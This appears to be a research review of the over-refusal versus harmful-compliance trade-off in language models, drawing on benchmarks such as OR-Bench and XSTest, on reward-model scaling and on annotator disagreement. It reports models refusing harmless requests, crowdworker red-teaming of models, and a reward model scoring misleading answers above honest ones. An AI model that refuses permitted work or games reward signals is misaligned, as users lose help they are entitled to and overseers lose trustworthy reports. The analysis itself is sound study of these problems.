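*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, a 2026 audit of 21 open models, correlates over-refusal with harmful compliance, the share of harmful prompts that draw an unsafe answer. A trade-off would make this correlation negative, so a result matching Cui and colleagues' would be about −0.89. The audit found −0.032 (p = 0.89). It reports over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%, but its table lists 0.04% for Mistral 7B.

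Discrimination and lean explain how both results are possible. On the $z$ scale, the rate of refusing harmless prompts is $\ell - d/2$ and the rate of answering harmful ones is $-\ell - d/2$, where $d$ is a model's discrimination and $\ell$ its lean towards refusal. If the two vary independently from model to model, with standard deviations $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_\ell$, the correlation between the error rates is

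$$r = \frac{\sigma_d^2/4 - \sigma_\ell^2}{\sigma_d^2/4 + \sigma_\ell^2}$$

If models differ only in how readily they refuse, their error rates on harmful and harmless requests have a correlation of −1, because models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones. The correlation is +1 if the models differ only in how well they tell the two kinds of request apart, because the better ones make fewer errors of both kinds. The published rates on OR-Bench's full set allow a comparison between the two studies.

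| Study | Models | Spread of lean | Spread of discrimination | Correlation from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 20 | 0.72 | 0.47 | −0.8 |
| The 2026 audit | 22 | 0.63 | 1.06 | −0.2 |

(The audit's table lists 22 models, one more than the count in its text.) Lean varied across models by similar amounts in both studies, but discrimination varied more than twice as much in the audit as in the other study.

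Both studies used OR-Bench, so the prompts cannot explain the difference between their results. The hard subset does not explain it either, because the correlation in Cui and colleagues' data is still about 0.89 on the full set for the 20 models with published results.

The judges account for part of the gap. Cui and colleagues counted any response to a harmful prompt other than a refusal as a failure. The audit counted only answers with unsafe content as failures, so a reply that corrected a harmful premise passed. Llama 3 8B answered 5.0% of the harmful prompts by the first standard and 0.3% by the second. The audit's two AI judges agreed closely on over-refusal (a correlation of 0.990) but poorly on harmful compliance (0.356). If those figures measure reliability, noise would shrink a true correlation of −0.89 to about −0.53, which is still stronger than any value in the audit's 95% range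 of about −0.46 to +0.41. The reliability figures are doubtful, because the audit reports perfect agreement between the judges on XSTest but also describes 50 disagreements there.

The choice of models explains more. The Hindi-language model Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. Without Airavata, the audit's correlation is about −0.4. The table shows rank correlations for other subsets of the audit's data.

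| Models included | Number | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22 | −0.3 |
| Without six models built for particular languages or regions | 16 | −0.5 |
| Without the three Qwen 2.5 models | 19 | −0.6 |
| Without either group | 13 | −0.8 |

Several of the regional models do badly on both kinds of prompt, while Qwen 2.5 does well on both. The remaining models show nearly the same trade-off that Cui and colleagues found. These selections were made after the results were known, so they illustrate an explanation but don't test it.

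A model's release date matters less than it might seem. Qwen 2.5, which is newer than most of the models in OR-Bench, shows that a developer can keep both error rates low. But the audit also includes Llama 2 and other models from 2023, and the models that weaken the trade-off by having high rates of both errors are less capable rather than older.

The trade-off may arise from how models represent prompts internally. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The classifiers separated harmful prompts from ordinary harmless ones well, but placed OR-Bench's harmless prompts with the harmful ones. Training a model to refuse harmful prompts would then tend to make it refuse OR-Bench's harmless ones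 too. The experiment used only 100 prompts of each kind, from different datasets, so the classifiers may have learned differences in topic or style instead of harm.

### Larger and smaller models of one family

Comparing model sizes within a family removes some of the differences between developers. The table uses Cui and colleagues' results on the hard harmless prompts and the harmful prompts. The discrimination figures have errors of about 0.1.

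| Model | Harmless refused | Harmful answered | Discrimination | Lean towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69.3% | 5.0% | 1.14 | +1.07 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.7% | 21.3% | 1.11 | +0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 9.0% | 1.84 | +0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.0% | 30.0% | 2.40 | −0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.0% | 21.0% | 2.36 | −0.37 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.0% | 2.0% | 1.21 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 62.0% | 3.0% | 1.58 | +1.09 |
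| Qwen1.5 7B | 39.2% | 15.0% | 1.31 | +0.38 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 50.7% | 4.4% | 1.69 | +0.86 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 46.9% | 5.6% | 1.67 | +0.76 |

Discrimination rises by 0.4 to 0.5 from the smallest model to the largest in three of the four families. The gain comes below 70 billion parameters. Discrimination does not improve from 70 to 405 billion parameters in Llama 3.1 or from 32 to 72 billion in Qwen1.5. Lean falls with size in the Llama and Gemma families but rises in Qwen1.5.

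The hard subset is slightly unfair to Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B, because their refusals helped decide which prompts went into it. But Llama 3 doesn't improve with size on the full set either, where its discrimination falls from 3.1 for the smaller model to 2.8 for the larger.

*FalseReject* (Zhang et al.) found no consistent relation between model size and over-refusal in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 fully complied with 78% of the harmless prompts, while the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fully complied with 56%. These results do not include harmful prompts, so the smaller model may just be more willing to answer any prompt.

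Developers may also tune each model size differently. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by starting from raw language models and tuning small and large ones on the same kinds of data. One set of example answers came from the Tülu 3 collection, and another contained long reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. In half the runs, they added 1,300 examples from *FalseReject*, which explain the harmless reading of a prompt and answer it. The table gives results for the smaller and then the larger model. The harmful prompts come from the benchmark StrongREJECT, and safe partial help counts as a success on both kinds of prompt.

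| Tuning data | Models | Harmful prompts, safe response | Harmless prompts, not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5B and 7B | 92.0%, 99.4% | 70.1%, 65.5% |
| Tülu 3 | Llama 3, 1B and 8B | 94.9%, 99.4% | 66.4%, 57.4% |
| Tülu 3 and FalseReject | Qwen 2.5, 0.5B and 7B | 95.5%, 100% | 95.6%, 99.2% |
| Tülu 3 and FalseReject | Llama 3, 1B and 8B | 97.4%, 99.7% | 97.1%, 98.8% |
| Reasoning | Qwen 2.5, 0.5B and 7B | 82.1%, 44.7% | 71.4%, 96.7% |
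| Reasoning | Llama 3, 1B and 8B | 67.4%, 38.3% | 88.0%, 97.3% |
| Reasoning and FalseReject | Qwen 2.5, 0.5B and 7B | 96.5%, 99.7% | 99.6%, 100% |
| Reasoning and FalseReject | Llama 3, 1B and 8B | 96.8%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

The effect of size depends on the training data. With the Tülu examples alone, the larger models refused more prompts, both harmful and harmless. With reasoning alone, they answered more of both, and gave far more unsafe answers to the harmful ones. With the *FalseReject* examples added, they did at least as well as the smaller models on both. This last result probably overstates the method's benefit, because the same process produced the training examples and the harmless test prompts. The two Llama models also come from slightly different releases. Even so, the reversal between the first and third pairs of rows is far too large to be chance. It is also consistent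 with the experiments on reward models, where whether a larger model became more or less cautious depended on the preference data.

Newer models show a milder version of the same result. *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 at 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on five sets of harmful prompts and five of harmless ones. The average share of safe answers to harmful prompts rose with model size, from 65.7% to 68.9% to 73.8%, while over-refusal stayed between 5% and 6%. When the system prompt included a one-sentence reminder not to answer questions that break the rules, the 4-billion model's share of safe answers rose to 77.9%, higher than the 14-billion model's share without the reminder, but its over-refusal doubled to 12.5%.

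These averages give discrimination of roughly 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 at the three sizes without the sentence, and 1.9, 2.1 and 2.3 with it. The sentence changed the lean but barely affected discrimination, as Gupta and Tanwisuth found for system prompts in general. Discrimination improved slightly with size.

### Attacks on models of three sizes

People who set out to make a model misbehave adapt to its answers, which a fixed list of prompts cannot do. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 such attempts on Anthropic's models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. They compared four types of model at each size:

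- a plain language model with one example conversation in its prompt
- the same model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour
- a model that wrote 16 answers, from which a reward model picked the two least harmful (rejection sampling)
- a model trained by reinforcement learning against that reward model

The workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. The reward model also scored every answer for harmlessness, and the researchers used the lowest score in each conversation.

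The models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew, according to the reward model's scores, which showed no trend with size for the other three types. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend for any type.

The difference between the two measures weakens the finding. Reinforcement learning had trained those models to raise the same kind of score that Ganguli and colleagues then used to test them, so larger models may partly have become better at getting high scores from the reward model. The workers' ratings don't depend on the reward model, but they are noisy. When reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, their agreement beyond chance was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

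Rejection sampling is the most relevant method for studying reward models, because it uses a reward model to choose between finished answers. Systems that used it were the hardest to attack at every size, but they did not become harder to attack as both the chat model and its reward model grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Perhaps even the small reward model could pick out a harmless answer among 16. Ganguli and colleagues thought that the chosen answers were often harmless because they were evasive, and their experiment included no harmless requests, where evasion would have counted as an error.

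### Successive releases

Developers often describe new releases as both safer and less likely to refuse. Cui and colleagues' results let readers check this claim for three product lines.

| Release | Hard harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 57.4% | 5.3% | 1.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 38.4% | 7.9% | 1.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 12.7% | 37.9% | 1.4 |
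| Claude 3 Opus | 91.0% | 1.9% | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8% | 3.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 9.7% | 21.3% | 2.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.0% | 0.6% | 1.3 |

The two error rates did not both fall in any of these model lines. GPT-3.5 Turbo ended with the same ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones as it had at the start, and only its overall tendency to refuse had changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused less than half as many harmless prompts as Claude 3 Opus and answered about one more harmful prompt per hundred, which is a real improvement in discrimination. The size of that improvement is exaggerated, though, because Claude 3 Opus helped to select the hard prompts. Prompt selection also exaggerates Gemini 1.5 Pro's apparent decline.

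In a better example from the 2026 audit, harmful compliance on OR-Bench fell from 4.3% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5 to 0.2% for the same size of Qwen2.5, while over-refusal stayed at 0.8 to 0.9%. On XSTest, the number of harmless prompts refused seems to have fallen from 11 to 2 out of 250. (The published rates of 2.44% and 0.44% correspond to whole numbers of prompts only as shares of all 450.) The improvement was not steady, since Qwen2, the release in between, refused 2.9% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts.

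All of these releases date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are no guide to how often today's leading models refuse. They are also poor evidence about scale, because a developer may change the model's size, training text, example answers, reward model and filters between releases, and usually publishes few of these details. The Qwen models improved at a nearly constant size, so the number of parameters cannot explain their progress, but the training text or the tuning could, since Alibaba changed both. OpenAI has never said whether the three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo differ in size. If they do not, tuning alone raised the share of harmful prompts answered from 5% to 38%, a larger change than Cui and colleagues found between the smallest and largest models in any family they tested.

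## How far people agree on the right answer to safety pairs

Agreement on safety pairs could also stop rising because people disagree about the labels, and a reward model of any size cannot match labels that contradict one another. But when the same crowdworkers judged harm and helpfulness, they agreed almost as often on harm. Users and developers disagree with each other far more about refusals, and that kind of disagreement can completely hide a real improvement.

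### Agreement about helpfulness and about harm

The most direct comparison comes from *Safe RLHF* (2023), the project behind the PKU-Alignment group's separate models of helpfulness and harm. Crowdworkers compared answers once for helpfulness and once for safety, and their verdicts agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. When workers gave a single overall verdict instead, agreement fell to 61.7%, presumably because each had to decide how much help makes up for how much harm.

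These rates give a rough estimate of the highest accuracy a reward model could reach. Suppose each worker picks the truly better answer with probability $q$, and the workers' errors are independent. Two workers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement $A$ is

$$A = q^2 + (1-q)^2 \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{2A-1}\right)$$

By this estimate, a perfect judge would match one worker's labels 81% of the time on helpfulness and 79% of the time on safety. The project's combined reward model scored 74.0% on helpfulness, and its model of harm scored 70.4%. If the two models were equally good, the extra disagreement about safety would put their scores about 1.5 points apart, which is less than half of the actual gap.

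In the study by Bai and colleagues, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on 63% of about 320 comparisons, which covered both helpfulness and harmlessness. By the same formula, each side would be right about 75% of the time. The study's equation for helpfulness puts a reward model with 52 billion parameters at just under 72% accuracy, which would leave it little room to improve. The 63% may be too low for the data as a whole, because the reward models were several points less accurate on this sample than on the full test set. Bai and colleagues also gave the workers no detailed rules, let them interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit, and chose them for the quality of their conversations rather than for how often their labels matched other people's.

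A reward model can still do better than the people who label its training data. The best one in that study scored 86% on the comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness by Askell and colleagues, while a team at Google reported an average human score of 75%. Random errors partly cancel when a model learns from many labels. If five people are each right 75% of the time and err independently, their majority answer is right about 90% of the time. But Anthropic researchers wrote those comparisons, so the 86% also reflects how well the crowdworkers' preferences matched the researchers' own. The reward model's three most confident mistakes involved honesty. It scored impressive but misleading answers above admissions of ignorance.

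The labelling procedure can affect agreement more than the subject being labelled does. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of questions and answers labelled for safety, 70 crowdworkers first judged whether each answer was safe and ranked the answers in a single step. They disagreed so much about harmlessness that a large part of the rankings was unusable. Splitting the work into two stages raised agreement by about 15%.

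Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, went further by showing their 28 annotators labels and analyses written by GPT-4. Crowdworkers and researchers agreed 83.8% of the time, and agreement between every pairing of crowdworkers, inspectors, managers, researchers and GPT-4 was between 82% and 88%. These figures do not separate helpfulness from harm, and the procedure raised them, because annotators saw GPT-4's advice before deciding and the project sent back for relabelling any batch that agreed too little with GPT-4's checks. Such high agreement shows that people applied the same rules, but they may also have repeated GPT-4's mistakes.

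People often disagree about pairs unrelated to safety too. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained annotators with members of the public on 209 pairs covering subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics. The two groups gave the same verdict 70% of the time and opposite verdicts 4.5% of the time, so most of their disagreements were about whether either answer was better. In *SHARD* (2026), three crowdworkers judged which answer was more helpful in each of 50 pairs. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.48, where 1 is perfect, and an AI judge matched the majority in 76% of cases.

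Language models also disagree about safety when they replace human annotators. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), several models labeled answers from BeaverTails as safe or unsafe, and any two of them, even from the same family, disagreed on 10 to 20% of the answers. According to the paper, people would probably disagree more, because earlier studies found that language models disagree less than people do on safety tasks.

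### What disputed labels do to a measured gain

Suppose 10% of the labels in a safety subset are wrong at random. A judge loses points on those pairs unless it happens to make the same mistake.

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 80% | 74% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 100% | 90% |

A true gain of 10 points is therefore measured as 8. The loss is larger in log-odds, where a true gain from 80% to 90% shrinks from 0.81 to 0.47. On that scale, a model that improved equally on safety and helpfulness would appear to improve a little over half as fast on these safety pairs as on perfectly labelled helpfulness pairs. Detecting the smaller gain would also take about twice as many pairs, assuming the same correlation between the two models' results.

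In the Safe RLHF data, random disagreement would shrink a 10-point gain to 6.2 points on helpfulness and 5.7 on safety. Both kinds of accuracy would appear to grow slowly, but at nearly the same rate, so random errors of this size cannot explain why one rises and the other stays level.

Disagreement about policy can keep a reward model's measured agreement from rising with scale. For example, 20% of a benchmark's pairs might be contested, with labels that follow one policy on refusals while the reward model's training data follow another. A small model gets 80% of the uncontested pairs right and guesses on the contested ones because it has learned too little about either policy. A larger model gets 90% of the uncontested pairs right but matches only 10% of the contested labels, because it has learned the policy in its training data well. Both models agree with 74% of the labels overall.

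| Model | Uncontested pairs (80% of the set) | Contested pairs (20%) | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 50% | 74% |
| Large | 90% | 10% | 74% |

The larger model is better when judged by its own training data, but its benchmark score is unchanged. If the benchmark had more contested pairs, the larger model's score would fall. This could explain why the effect of model size on safety depended so heavily on the preference data in Wang and colleagues' experiments, though nobody has counted the contested pairs in their tests.

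Random labelling errors are even less likely to explain flat results on benchmarks whose labels researchers have checked. One reward model ranked all 154 of XSTest's should-refuse pairs correctly, and another scored 97.3% on the safety items in RewardBench 2. Unless that second model had learned the same mistakes as the labellers, at most about 3% of those labels can be wrong. A true 10-point gain in accuracy would then still be measured as more than 9 points.

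The evidence from RMB is less certain. People agreed with GPT-4 on 78% of a sample of RMB's harmlessness pairs, yet the best Skywork reward model agreed with GPT-4 on 82.8% of the harder lists. The sample may have contained unusually difficult pairs. If it didn't, this model predicts GPT-4's verdicts better than people do, and further gains might bring it closer to GPT-4 but not to human judgement.

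### Refusals that divide annotators

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why people disagree, using two datasets that kept each annotator's verdict. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. On 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators preferred opposite answers and at least one annotator had a clear preference. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, some of which overlap.

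| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |

In MultiPref, annotators disagreed about which of two refusals was better four times as often as they disagreed about whether to refuse at all. In one example, the question assumes that Latinos are privileged, and one answer gently qualifies the assumption while the other apologises and corrects it. Pairs like this are common in RMB, where both answers may be harmless, and rare in RewardBench, where a refusal is usually paired with a harmful text. Disputed labels are therefore likely to lower scores more on RMB.

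The percentages are shares of all disagreements, so they do not show how often people disagree when they see a refusal. Researchers would also need to count the refusal pairs on which annotators agreed to find out whether annotators disagree more on refusal pairs than on others. Safety probably appears so often in MultiPref because the dataset includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

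Zhang and colleagues also scored reward models against every annotator's verdict instead of the majority's. On MultiPref, their own model with 8 billion parameters agreed with 66.3% of the verdicts, a Skywork model with 27 billion agreed with 65.1%, and Nvidia's Nemotron reward model with 70 billion agreed with 63.8%. This is not a clean test of size, because the smallest model had an advantage from being trained on MultiPref. Still, when annotators split two against two, a model of any size that gives one verdict per pair can agree with only half of them.

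Ordinary reward models score two answers almost as far apart when annotators are sharply split as when they agree. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict scores from 1 to 5. The average gap between its scores for the two answers was 1.57 points when annotators agreed, 1.34 when they had strong but opposite preferences, and 0.86 when most of them called the pair a tie. A chat model trained on these scores would learn one side's view of the disputed pairs.

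As an alternative, the researchers trained a model that gives each answer an average reward $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, fitted to the whole range of annotators' verdicts. It flags a pair as disputed when

$$|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$$

is low, where $\lambda$ is a constant chosen on separate data. If we draw one disputed and one undisputed pair at random, this measure ranks them correctly 62% of the time on MultiPref, compared with 46% for an ordinary reward model and 50% for guessing. Its preference agreement was no worse. The method is better than nothing, but it is far from reliable enough to clean a benchmark by itself.

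### Users, AI judges and written policies

People who use a chat model for their own purposes view refusals much less favorably than annotators, who work from instructions. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) studied 49,938 single-question comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers to their own prompt and vote for one or call a tie. A classifier sorted the answers by whether they refused, and whether the reason was ethical ("I can't help with that because it may be harmful") or technical ("I don't have access to live data"). Pasch then asked GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B to judge the same pairs.

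Ethical refusals won 8% of the users' votes, 31% of GPT-4o's verdicts and 27% of Llama's. The difference is partly because users called far more ties, which the table leaves out.

| Kind of answer | Wins with users | Wins with GPT-4o | Wins with Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 53% | 50% | 50% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |
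| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |

Ethical refusals win 18 to 24 points more often with the AI judges than with users, while technical refusals win only 1 to 5 points more often. Pasch still found a gap on ethical refusals after controlling for length and for how closely an answer follows the prompt's wording. An ethical refusal then lowered the chance of winning by 32 points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o.

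Pasch's explanation is that developers train these models to favor refusals, so they rate other models' refusals more highly. Another possible explanation is that the user wrote the prompt and wanted an answer, while the judge reads it as an outsider. Asking people to vote on prompts that strangers wrote would help separate the two explanations.

Zhang and colleagues' result is compatible with Pasch's, though the two seem to conflict. On disputed MultiPref pairs where one answer complied and the other refused, their AI judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. Pasch's judges also preferred the other answer over an ethical refusal more often than not, but less strongly than users did. And paid annotators had disagreed on the MultiPref pairs, so at least some people had a reason to prefer the refusal.

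Much of the users' dislike may be a reaction to over-refusal. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, found that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag about 70% of the prompts that had received an ethical refusal. Many of these were jokes or questions about cheating in video games. But refusals still lost most votes on flagged prompts, winning 20% excluding ties, compared with 11% on unflagged prompts. They won about 31% on prompts flagged for illegal activity.

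Users also sometimes act on this dislike by leaving the conversation. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used the randomness in chat models' answers as a natural experiment. The study compared conversations that began with nearly identical prompts but in which the same model refused one user and answered another. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and chat log with precise enough results, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. The drop was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. A user may leave because a refusal has ended a harmful plan, so neither votes nor departures show that the refusal was wrong.

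On safety pairs, "preference agreement" can therefore mean agreement with a written policy about what a chat model should do, or agreement with what the person asking would choose. The two nearly always coincide on a question about the fall of the Berlin Wall but are likely to conflict on a request for hidden tracking software. A reward model that predicted Arena votes perfectly would usually rank the refusal lower, so it would fail most of RewardBench's should-refuse pairs. Training a reward model further on votes would raise its agreement with users but lower its safety score.

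Ratings from people who did not write the prompt do not fully resolve this conflict. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study with about 480 participants, the way a model responded explained about 22% of the variation in people's ethical judgements, while whether the user's intent was harmful or innocent explained only 0.04%. Written policies often treat intent as decisive. A benchmark labelled by people like these would mostly measure how politely and fully a model responds, and might contain little information about when it should refuse.

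### Removing the disputed cases

Benchmark builders usually leave out cases on which people disagree. Malik and colleagues did this for the safety items in RewardBench 2 and also checked half of those items by hand. They filtered other domains too, requiring two language models to agree on factuality labels and verifying every mathematics item themselves.

Filtering out disputed pairs raises the score that a good reward model can reach and makes a failure easier to interpret. Disputed labels are therefore an unlikely cause of the slight fall in safety scores from 8 to 70 billion parameters in the reported experiments. But the benchmark cannot show whether larger models handle contested requests better. If general knowledge helps most with subtle cases, such as a question about poisons from someone who may be a novelist or a nurse, the filter removes the items on which size would matter.

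Filtering by disagreement also removes an unusual number of refusals. Zhang and colleagues used one of their models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real conversations scored by AI judges. On 21 of them, the disagreement was about whether to comply or refuse, and the benchmark's AI judge favoured the complying answer every time. They recommend removing such prompts from tests of general ability, since the judge would otherwise penalise a chat model for consistently following a cautious policy. Removing them from a test of refusal, however, would take out much of what the test is meant to measure.

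Another option is to keep the disputed pairs and report them separately. A benchmark could publish each annotator's verdict, the written policy behind the official label, and a score against each. Researchers could then see whether a larger reward model had become less accurate or had merely come to agree less with one group and more with another.

### When the better answer changes

A label that everyone once accepted can become outdated. Many safety pairs are based on the assumption that a chat model must either refuse or comply. Under newer policies, the best answer is often a third kind, which helps as much as it safely can. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training of this kind. The training is "output-centric", meaning it depends on whether the answer would do harm, not only on whether the prompt looks harmful.

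Suppose a user asks which cleaning products produce poisonous gas when mixed. One answer refuses, another warns which products to keep apart and explains what to do after an accident, and a third gives instructions for making a large amount of the gas. Both the older policy of strict refusal and the newer policy of safe completion rank the refusal above the instructions. They differ on the warning, which strict refusal ranks below the refusal and safe completion ranks above it.

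Some labels therefore go out of date sooner than others. The labels on RewardBench's pairs with dangerous prompts should stay correct for a fairly long time, because the rejected answers are harmful under either policy. Labels that prefer a refusal to a careful partial answer go out of date first. RewardBench 2 falls somewhere in between, because much depends on how its criteria treat an answer that helps with only the safe part of a request.

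Partial help may also bring policies closer to users' wishes. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, people reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to partial compliance. Similarly, in Chatbot Arena, answers that raised an ethical concern but still helped won 27% of the votes against ordinary answers, while refusals on ethical grounds won only 4%. The classifier recorded only that the answers that helped contained a disclaimer and attempted the task, so they were not necessarily safe.

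The change in policy creates a new labelling problem because people now have to judge degrees of help and harm. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests safe completion on prompts that could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose, and it grades helpfulness and the severity of harm separately. It checked its automatic grader against four computer science students on 120 prompts. The grader tended to give lower marks for helpfulness than the students did. A grader with that bias could undervalue the partial help the new policies are meant to encourage.

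A reward model trained under a newer policy would be in the same position as the larger model in the example with contested pairs. The better it learned to prefer safe partial help, the more often it would disagree with old labels that favour refusal. To find out how many of the larger models' apparent errors are really differences of policy, researchers could relabel an older benchmark under a current policy and score the same small and large reward models on both sets of labels.
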